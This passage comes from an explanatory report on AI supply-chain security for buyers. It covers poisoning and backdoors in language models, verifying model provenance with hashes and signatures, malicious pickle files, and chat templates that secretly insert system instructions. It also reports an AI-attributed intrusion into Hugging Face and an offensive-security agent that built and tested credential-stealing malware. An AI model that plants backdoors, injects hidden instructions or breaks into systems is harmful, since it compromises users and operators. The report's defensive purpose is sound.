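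Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, had a much larger effect. In the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

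Clean training afterwards weakened the backdoors, but not consistently. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In Llama, a long run of clean fine-tuning brought the success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut it to below 30%. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer unaware of a backdoor would not know which examples to write.

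### Do more complex backdoors need more data?

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that producing gibberish and switching languages are very simple behaviours, and they did not put the 72 models through the training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that their result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

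Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then turned them into agents that type computer commands, using only clean data for the later stages. The poisoning was meant to make the agents run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% in every run. With 2,500, it was 1.4% in the largest model. With about 500,000, or 0.1% of the tokens, the rate averaged 92.7% for a trigger that occurred naturally in the user's request, but only 10.5% for a rare string hidden in surrounding text.

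These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. On a single attempt, the averages were 50.9% and 1.8%. The single-attempt figures describe one use of the agent, while the 32-attempt figures are more relevant to an attacker who can wait for the trigger to come up many times.

Hu and colleagues also report results that fit poorly with the idea that the number of documents needed stays constant. In single runs, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The difference may be due to chance, because repeated runs at the higher poisoning rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% for the rare string.

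| Stage poisoned | Hidden behaviour | Too few | Enough | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Write gibberish | 100 | 250 | Souly and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Switch to German | Not a fixed number | 50 to 90 | Souly and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Secretly send out credentials | Fewer than 750 | Often about 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Pretraining | Run an attacker's command | 250 | About 500,000 | Hu and colleagues |

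The meaning of "enough" differs between these experiments, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. The number can also be much lower than 250. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in one small fine-tuning set, and a larger model needed 15 or fewer. A buyer can take 250 as evidence that a tiny share of the data can be dangerous, but should not assume that a dataset with fewer poisoned examples is safe.

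### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. In one dataset of about three million images, a single domain met both criteria, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in the domains they sampled from LAION-400M. This search covered one method, a few years ago, so it provides little evidence about poisoned text or poisoning by contractors.

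The best-known case since then is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. The Alliance describes this as a case of the network's content entering the chatbots' training data.

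NewsGuard's test cannot establish that, because many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and put the pages they find into the model's prompt. A chatbot can then repeat a false article without any change to its weights. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but it quotes a passage in which NewsGuard refers to "retrieved data".

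A smaller academic test, described in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, 2025), also found much less repetition of disinformation. The test, run from Manchester and Bern, put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to four chatbots. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The chatbots were more likely to refer to these sites on subjects with little other coverage, which researchers call data voids. Different prompts could explain much of the gap between this result and NewsGuard's. Ridl, a publication on Russian affairs, notes that the academics published a detailed method, while NewsGuard did not fully disclose its own.

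Official statements that data poisoning "is already happening" need the same scrutiny. The Pravda network is reasonable evidence for them if they mean that people are trying to influence chatbots by publishing false material. But none of these tests supports the claim that a model in use has learned planted behaviour from its training data. Better evidence for that would be planted pages in a saved copy of the training data, together with a difference between models trained with and without them. Repeating the prompts with web search turned off would at least rule out retrieval.

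The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders can inspect the training data of commercial models, and a working backdoor gives users no reason to look for one.

### Checking a dataset in order

A buyer can rarely inspect the data behind a pretrained model, and has to ask the developer which of the following checks it carried out. Fine-tuning data is easier to access. Suppose the start-up agrees to show the insurer its claims documents, which are 40,000 letters with model replies.

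The insurer should first find out who wrote each group of letters, who wrote the replies, and who could edit either before training. Anyone can add text to a set of real customers' letters by sending one in. For web data, the insurer should also ask whether the developer removes user comments or filters them separately, as Graf and colleagues recommend. Ordinary quality filters evaluate whole pages, so a bad comment can get through on a page with a good article.

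The next thing to check is the snapshot date. For a dataset of links, this means checking both when the list was compiled and when the developer downloaded the contents, because a longer gap gives domains more time to expire and attackers more time to buy them. Even a new list may contain expired domains, because collection can take months. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. For Wikipedia and similar sites, the developer can compare the snapshot with a later one and look at text that moderators have since removed.

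The buyer can then compare the hashes with the publisher's. As with model weights, a match shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. If a contractor slipped 50 bad replies into the 40,000 before the start-up calculated the hash, every exact copy will contain them and still match. A digital signature can add evidence about who published the file, but it can't show whether the data was poisoned before it was signed.

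Hashes for web data also have practical problems. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed by August 2022, and they saw no sign of malice in the sample they examined. Websites often resize and replace images, so a developer who rejects every mismatch may lose almost half of the dataset. The buyer should also ask what the hashes cover and whether anyone checked them. One version of LAION-5B had hashes for the links and captions but not for the images. Two older datasets had image hashes, but nearly all unofficial download tools did not check them.

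The data should stay in storage that no training program can read until the checks are finished. The developer should then train on this copy instead of downloading from the links again, because the content at those links could have changed. Investigators can also examine the copy if a problem appears later.

Filters can remove duplicates, nonsense and documents unlike the rest, and would probably catch some of the gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. They are much less useful against varied, well-written poison. Removing duplicate documents made no difference to the planted comments in the study by Graf and colleagues. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary documents was harder to filter than poison in the form of obvious chat transcripts, and also worked better. With the naturally occurring trigger, the ordinary documents had a success rate of 92.7%, compared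 with 3.2% for the transcripts.

For labelled data, a simple count can reveal more than a general outlier filter. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's dataset, a table of labels by user would have shown 100 suspicious programs on Alice's machine, all marked benign. The insurer could make the same table for each repair shop, broker and postcode, and read the letters wherever the proportion of approved claims looks odd.

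Reading a random sample is a sensible way to judge the general quality of a dataset but a poor way to find a few planted documents. The following figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad document on sight.

| Documents in dataset | Bad documents | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes a bad one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% | About 580 |
| 1 million | 250 | 22% | About 11,900 |
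| 10 million | 250 | 2.5% | About 119,000 |
| 100 million | 250 | 0.25% | About 1.2 million |

In the ten-million-document dataset, each randomly chosen document has a 99.9975% chance of being clean, so a sample of 1,000 has a 97.5% chance (0.999975^1,000) of containing no poisoned documents. At two minutes per document, reading 119,000 documents would take one person about 4,000 hours, or roughly two working years.

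Sampling by source improves the chance of finding poisoned documents. If all 250 bad documents came from one website that contributed 100,000 pages, sampling about 1,200 of those pages would give a 95% chance of finding one. This is another reason to record every document's origin, since reviewers can then spend more time on sources that strangers can edit. In a real review, the chances will be lower than those in the table because a reviewer may read a well-written planted document without noticing anything wrong.

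If one source remains suspect, the developer can train one model with it and one without it, keeping the base model and settings the same. This may be affordable for a small fine-tuning job, but few buyers could repeat a pretraining run. Each version needs several training runs because results can vary widely by chance. In one mixture that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, four runs ended with almost identical training scores, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

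Paired training shows general damage well, and it can show bias if the test questions cover the affected subject. The insurer could compare the two models' decisions for each repair shop. Paired training is much weaker at detecting backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. As with BadNets, the tests did not contain the trigger, so the buyer would have to look for the backdoor in the finished weights.

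## Confirming that a model comes from its stated maker

A buyer needs to know who made a model before testing its weights. The name on a download page is weak evidence, because anyone can open an account on a model hub and copy a well-known model's name and description.

### Impersonation and account takeover

The security company Pluto Security found attackers doing this on a large scale in autumn 2026, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attackers used seven Hugging Face accounts to upload 31 malicious repositories (model pages with their files), which they passed off as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. The repositories were downloaded more than 32,000 times in total. One repository accounted for 28,412 of those downloads, and it contained no model, only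 a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

Hugging Face removed accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out, a copy of the most popular repository was still available from another account. Pluto's researchers warn against treating the download count as the number of infected servers. They estimate that the attackers' main wallet received about $5,000, which suggests the damage was smaller than the download count implies.

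Popularity and a well-written model card are both poor evidence that a model is genuine. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its uploader had copied the real model card almost word for word and added a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The fake was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads before the company removed it.

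Attackers can also use a maker's real account. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A token works like a password for programs, so a thief could use one to upload files under its owner's name. Some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so a single stolen token could affect many of them.

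| Failure | How the buyer gets the wrong file | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | An impostor's page resembles the maker's | Follow the link from the maker's own website |
| Stolen account | A thief uploads files to the real page | Signature from an identity that the thief does not control |
| Abandoned name | The maker deletes its account, the hub lets a stranger register the name, and old links lead to the stranger's files | Exact revision and a hash recorded earlier |
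| Altered mirror | Someone republishes the model elsewhere with changes | Hash or signature from the original maker |
| Replaced file | New contents appear under the same name after approval | Exact revision and an internal copy |

### What hashes, signatures and build records prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in a file of many gigabytes produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A match between the downloaded file's hash and the published one is only as reliable as the source of the published hash, since someone who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it.

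A digital signature connects the hash to an identity. The maker creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only someone with the secret key could have produced it.

A model usually consists of several files, which would be awkward to sign separately. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a manifest, a list of the hashes of all the files. The buyer verifies the manifest's signature, recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the files, and rejects the model if any hash differs from the manifest.

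The manifest should include templates, configuration files and code as well as weights. Checking a signature on the weights alone would not detect the modified wrapper in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. Signing the whole bundle and verifying the signature when the model runs would prevent that attack. Publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they expect users to edit templates and configuration files.

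Publishers also have to protect their secret keys, possibly for years. Sigstore, a project that followed the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, removes that burden by using a new pair of keys for each signing. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that account. The publisher then signs the model, Sigstore records the event in a public log that people can add to but not rewrite, and the publisher can throw the secret key away.

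The log cannot stop a thief from signing in the maker's name, but it records the signature where the maker can find it. As Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, this protects users only if publishers check the log for signatures they did not make. The log also lets buyers confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, rather than one an attacker prepared just for them.

A signed build record goes further and describes how the model was made. For example, it might list the program, base model and dataset used in fine-tuning, with the hash of each. The maker or its training system signs the record. The Coalition for Secure AI also allows for signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test.

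The signature on such a record shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim itself may be false. The Coalition expects buyers to stop trusting a claimant who turns out to have lied, but this does not protect the first buyer deceived. Cryptographers have devised proofs that show a model came from a given training run without revealing the training data, but according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, nobody had made them practical for large models.

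A valid signature therefore proves who published a model but does not show that the model is sound. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* could have signed the backdoored network, and the signature would have passed every check. Google (2025) recommends signing models during training and verifying them before every use, but accepts that this works only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

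| Evidence | What a successful check proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is the one from which someone calculated the hash | Who that was |
| Valid signature | Someone using the stated identity signed this exact file | Whether a thief was using the identity, and whether the model is safe |
| Signed build record | The signer claims to have made the file in this way | Whether the claim is true |

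### Checking one download

Suppose the insurer decides to ask its contractor to compress version 1.0 of the official model, rather than use the volunteer's compressed file or the start-up's undocumented merge.

The insurer first needs to find the maker's official account on the hub. It should follow the link from the maker's own website, because a search on the hub can return impostors, and then check the account name letter by letter. A badge showing that the hub has verified the account helps, but an attacker who takes over the account gets the badge too.

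Next, the insurer should record the full identifier of the exact revision it wants and configure its software to request it. Model hubs keep a history of each repository and give every revision an identifier, a long string calculated from its contents. A label such as "version 1.0" or "latest" is not enough, because the maker can later attach it to different files. If a stranger takes over the account name and uploads new files, a request for the old identifier should fail instead of fetching them.

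The insurer then calculates the hash of every file and compares it with a hash from outside the hub, perhaps from the maker's website or staff. If the maker gives no hashes, the insurer could download the same version from a second official source and compare the files. A match would make tampering at one of the two sites less likely, but an attacker could still have altered the files before the maker sent them to both. A mismatch can be innocent, as it probably was in the Caffe Model Zoo, but the insurer should still wait for an explanation before it installs anything.

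If the maker signs its models, the insurer should decide which signer's identity it will accept before it runs the verification program. Anyone with a suitable account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so the Qwen2 impostors could have signed their files too. A valid signature is little evidence of who made the model unless the insurer also checks who signed it. For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI tells buyers to check the identity against their own policy before checking the files.

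The kind of identity behind a signature also affects how much protection it gives. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signed each model using the uploader's hub account. This is easy for publishers, but someone who steals an account could also get a malicious model signed. A signature tied to the maker's own company login or training system would be harder to fake through the hub.

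Finally, the insurer copies the approved files to internal storage that only a few people can change. It can sign this copy with its own key and block its production servers from downloading models from the internet. The Coalition advises verifying files immediately after download and again just before loading them, because someone could alter them in between. If the maker releases a new version, the insurer treats it as a new model and repeats the checks.

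Someone has to make sure the second verification happens. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), verification on the download path is still largely manual. However, the Sigstore project offers a tool that verifies a model's signature as part of starting the program that uses it. The tool is for Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many servers.

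### Compressed copies

The contractor's compressed file will have a different hash from the official one, and the maker's signature will not cover it. The same problem affects most people who run models on their own computers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a popular file format for quantised models. The person who quantises a model is usually not its maker. They can sign the new file, but their signature does not show that the file is a faithful copy of the original.

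An independent party could test this by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes. Unlike training, the conversion is repeatable on a single machine. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of computer, software build and quantisation type ten times each, and each combination produced an identical file in all ten runs. But on a different type of processor, the same program could round some calculations differently and store slightly different weights. The independent party therefore needs to know how the publisher built and ran the program.

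None of the 198 repositories recorded enough of this information, partly because GGUF has no field for it. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) were available in principle. Nineteen model cards listed the release of the conversion program, but none listed the full build settings.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. They could reproduce one using only the information on the model cards. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on x86 processors, the type in most servers. They also recalculated one model's calibration data from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished file. A publisher therefore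 has to supply the calibration data itself.

So the result of zero out of 198 reflects poor records and is not evidence of tampering. The insurer can avoid the problem by asking the contractor to save the program, its settings and any calibration data, and repeating the conversion on a second machine. Liu and Tsai found one compiler setting that gave identical files on both types of machine they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they checked. Matching files would show that the contractor quantised the official model faithfully, but they would not rule out an original designed to become harmful when quantised, because a faithful conversion would reproduce the harm.

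### How many models have signatures

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that models need the protections that software developers already use. They compare training data to a program's dependencies, training to building the program, and the finished model to the program itself. An attacker can interfere at each of these points, and a model card offers little protection because a dishonest publisher can write anything in it. They argue that model hubs can add signing themselves without waiting for the rest of the software to settle, though they acknowledge the view that signing is not the most urgent problem and that the tools are still changing too fast.

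Few publishers have signed their models so far. Hugging Face lets them sign changes to a repository with their own keys, but two studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of models used this feature. There appears to be no later count, and the figure predates the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, released in 2025, which defines a standard format for signed manifests. Nvidia uses this format to sign the models in its NGC catalogue. The Kaggle work was an experiment, so it does not show that signing is now routine there.

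Experience with ordinary software suggests that few publishers will sign their work if signing is optional. The Python Package Index, the main source of Python software, let publishers add signatures but dropped the feature because few used it and users could not verify many of the signatures. Maven Central, which distributes Java software, requires signatures. A large buyer could also get makers to sign their models by making a verifiable signature a condition of purchase. For most models on open hubs, though, the buyer will have to rely on hashes, exact revisions and a careful check of the publisher's account.

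### Depending on one hub

Hugging Face had more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies on its platform in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that a lack of alternative suppliers is a risk even if each supplier is trustworthy. A fault at Hugging Face, or a decision to remove a model, could affect thousands of buyers on the same day.

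Attackers can also target the hub itself. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reports that an intruder broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, though the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. A buyer that recorded hashes before such a breach can check its own models without relying on the hub's investigation.

Signing can protect a buyer from a malicious distributor who alters a model, but only if the maker signs the model and the buyer verifies the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is therefore too strong. Where the hub also vouches for the signer's identity, as in the Kaggle experiment, a dishonest hub could probably sign in a maker's name, although the public log would record the signature.

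In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The purchase had not closed by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), and still needs clearance from regulators. Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open to every model maker and not to require the use of its own chips. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

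A change of owner does not affect the hash of a file the buyer already has, or a signature the maker produced with its own identity. It may affect anything the buyer relies on the hub to do, such as verifying accounts, keeping old revisions available and ranking search results. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so the hub's owner would promote its own models alongside its competitors'. A buyer that depends on the hub should save each approved model with its licence and model card, find a second official source if one exists, and reread the hub's terms if the sale goes through.

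## Checking model files and software for malicious code

A valid signature shows who published a file, but the publisher may have put malware in it. The buyer therefore also has to examine the file's contents before any program loads the model, because loading it can be enough to run an attacker's code.

### How loading a model can run code

Before a computer can use a model's weights, a program has to rebuild the model's structure around them, and it may follow instructions in the downloaded files to do so.

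A pickle file stores an object as a series of steps for recreating it, and one kind of step makes Python call a named function. Developers need this to save objects more complicated than lists of numbers. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while reading the file. The command runs with all the permissions of the person or service that loaded the model. The model may work normally afterwards, so the user may not notice anything.

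PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, saves models in a container built around pickle. Since version 2.6, its loading function has by default accepted only a restricted set of steps, which blocks ordinary pickle attacks. But it is hard to write a list of permitted steps that admits every legitimate model. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that an earlier tool, PickleBall, blocked the malicious files in its evaluation but also failed to load 20% of harmless models. Developers whose models fail to load can turn the protection off, and Nguyen and colleagues found that developers often bypass such security settings.

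Custom code is a more open way to do the same thing. If the standard libraries don't support a model's design, its maker can put Python files in the repository and name them in the configuration file. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to refuse these files unless the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) points out that the code then has the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. The format of the weights makes no difference, because the library runs the Python files separately.

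This safeguard works only if the library enforces it. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, report flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image, video and audio models with close to 200,000 installations a day. The library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the model in another. In several situations, the loading step ran code that the check had missed, without the user's permission. One attack required changing the repository within a gap of about 0.3 seconds, so it would affect only an occasional user of a popular model. Others did not depend on timing. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives the flaws severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10.

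Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, which came out about three months before Zaban and Shani published the details on 27 July 2026. A buyer whose contractor had not updated the library since March would still have been exposed. One of the flaws also affected models loaded from a folder on the user's disk, where the library made no check. Copying an approved model to internal storage would not have protected against this if the copy included a malicious Python file.

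Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. After a user approved a repository's custom code, the library could fetch a newer version the user had never seen. It printed a warning but ran the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

A malicious dataset can also run code if the software that processes it has similar weaknesses. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began this way. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two entry routes. In both, according to Zaban and Shani, a malicious dataset exploited a weakness in the company's data-processing system to run code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into other internal systems. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards.

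### What pickle, safetensors and GGUF files can carry

Safetensors is a file format designed to hold model weights but no executable code. Each file starts with a list of tensors (blocks of numbers) that gives the shape and position of each, followed by the numbers themselves. GGUF, the usual format for quantised models, has a similar layout but includes much more descriptive information, so a single file contains everything needed to run the model.

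| What the download can contain | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that run on loading | Yes | No | No |
| Chat template | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the file |
| Extra bytes outside the weights | Yes | No, the loader rejects the file | Yes, after the last tensor |
| Data hidden within the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Python files in the same repository | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the usual GGUF programs ignore them |

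The "No" in the first row applies only to the file format. A bug in the program that reads the file could still let a specially constructed file run code, as has happened with images and documents, so the buyer has to keep that program up to date.

The difference in the third row comes from how programs read the files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that GGUF programs read only the byte ranges listed at the start of the file. Someone can therefore add a complete Windows program to the end without affecting the model. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly.

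Researchers showed in 2021 that an attacker can also hide malware in the least significant digits of the weights, where changes barely affect the model's answers. This works in any format, and it is the threat that the joint guidance addresses in its question about malware in weights. Hidden bytes of either kind do nothing until another program extracts and runs them. A buyer with limited time should therefore look first for anything that could extract them, such as a pickle instruction, a Python file or a command that the model asks the user to run.

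Choosing safetensors removes the pickle risk, but developers have been slow to switch. Of the 24 models derived from the small sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues traced, only four had moved to safetensors.

### How a chat template can hide instructions

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text a language model receives. It adds markers to show where the system instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies begin. The software running the model runs the template before every reply. Templates can contain conditions and loops because they have to handle features such as tool use and optional reasoning modes.

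An attacker can use these ordinary features to add text that the user never sees. Suppose someone changes the template in the insurer's model so that it adds an instruction to recommend payment whenever a claims letter contains a certain phrase. The template puts the instruction where the insurer's own standing instructions go, so the model treats it as coming from the insurer. The template is still just assembling text, as templates normally do. Like the modified wrapper in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, the changed template is a backdoor outside the weights.

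Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested the attack on 18 open-weight models from seven families, using four programs to run them. On factual questions, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. They measured no loss of accuracy without the trigger. Their change added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, which makes it easy to overlook.

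They also tested agents. In one set of tasks, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time against two models but only 19% against a third, mainly because of how that model carried out its reasoning steps rather than because it refused. Defences against prompt injection made little difference. Most of them examine or mark off text from users, documents and tools, but the hidden instruction doesn't come from any of these. One defence reduced the attack success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

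Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face to see whether its security checks would flag them. The checks, which covered known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and other flaws in model files, raised no warning. They all scan for harmful code, and the models' templates contained only text and simple conditions. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

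In 2024, a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a malicious template execute Python commands. The library's developers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that cannot reach the rest of the computer. A sandbox does not stop a template from adding hidden instructions to the model's input, because that text goes to the model and not to the operating system. A buyer therefore still has to read the template, even if the vendor says that its software runs templates in a sandbox.

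### Malicious models on Hugging Face in November 2026

Template attacks have since appeared outside research settings. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Users had downloaded the models 2,428 times by the next day.

Two of the models had a Windows program hidden after the weights. The program could steal passwords and control the computer remotely. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the account created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded both models with clean templates. On 26 November, it replaced the templates with versions that made the models begin every answer with a command. If a user ran the command in Windows, it extracted the hidden program from the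 model file and started it.

Because of the delay, a buyer who inspected only the template on 23 November would have found nothing wrong. The hidden program was already in the file but could not run by itself. If the buyer's software then fetched the latest version automatically, it would have received the malicious template a few days later, which is one reason to pin the exact revision.

The other three models targeted agents. When the user's message contained a phrase common in everyday questions, the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

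The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading any of these models did no harm by itself. The user also had to run the suggested command or give an agent access to the command line. Some of the 1,946 downloads of the first two models probably happened before the attacker changed the templates. The number of infected computers could therefore be far below 2,428.

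The count of five malicious models, on the other hand, is almost certainly too low. Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes in public repositories on one hub on one day. It did not cover private repositories or other websites, although one of the two accounts also had a copy of its model on Ollama, another service for sharing models. It could not count models that Hugging Face had already removed, or clean ones that an attacker planned to change later. The first account had created 12 more repositories, still empty, with names that anticipated future model releases. A scan of templates and stray bytes also does not find malicious pickle files, malicious Python code or backdoors in the weights. Five is therefore a minimum for two kinds of attack, not an estimate of how many of the 3.3 million models are dangerous.

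A case from two days earlier shows what such a count can leave out. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a small fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2. The repository contained no real model but had three ways of running the same credential-stealing program: custom Python code, malicious pickle files and a template that tried to escape its sandbox.

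JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. The agent was ARTEX, which is designed for offensive security work and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine. The program worked as designed and published the agent's own access key and database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

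The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to see how a loading program would respond. Five hours after the first model, it published another with no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about this one because there was no pickle file to scan and the malicious code was in ordinary Python files. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, so they were already offline when Malspark ran its scan. JFrog found no sign of any victims.

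### Why a warning often means an unsafe format

A buyer who looks up models in a public security database will find far more warnings than confirmed attacks. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models flagged in one such database and found that 22.1% of them appeared in public code. The most referenced was a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself, which developers mostly use in automated tests. It had 976 references in 350 repositories.

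Another flagged model was YOLO11, a popular object detector published by its maker, Ultralytics. Developers had fine-tuned 100 other models directly from it. Scanners flag files that contain potentially dangerous constructs, many of which legitimate developers also use. Nobody has suggested that Ultralytics or Hugging Face planted malware in the flagged models.

Most flags probably do not indicate an attack. By April 2025, the database covered 1.4 million repositories, so the flagged models made up at most about 1.2% of those it had scanned. In spring 2026, Ali and Case ran 105,000 recently uploaded Hugging Face models under observation and found malicious behaviour in 41, or about 0.04%. The comparison is rough because they used different models and a different method, but the gap between the two rates is large.

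A flagged file can still be a problem for the buyer. If a company routinely loads pickle files with the protections off, an attacker who gains access to a trusted maker's account can replace a harmless file with a malicious one, and the company's software will run it. Developers also fine-tune flagged models and share the results. Nguyen and colleagues counted 419 such models, with 22,963 downloads in total. The database had flagged only 43 of them, but the rest are not necessarily safe, because some had never been scanned, including most of the 24 derivatives of the sentiment classifier.

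Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how developers use flagged models. In some files, the line of code that loaded the flagged model also turned on trust_remote_code. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's origin. However, the method finds only common patterns, so it could miss a few careful developers, and it cannot detect checks that a company carries out before its programmers receive the model.

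When a scanner gives a warning, the buyer should check what triggered it. If the scanner flagged only the file's format, the buyer can ask the maker for a safetensors version. If it found an instruction that runs a system command or opens a network connection, the buyer should reject the file.

### How much file scanners miss

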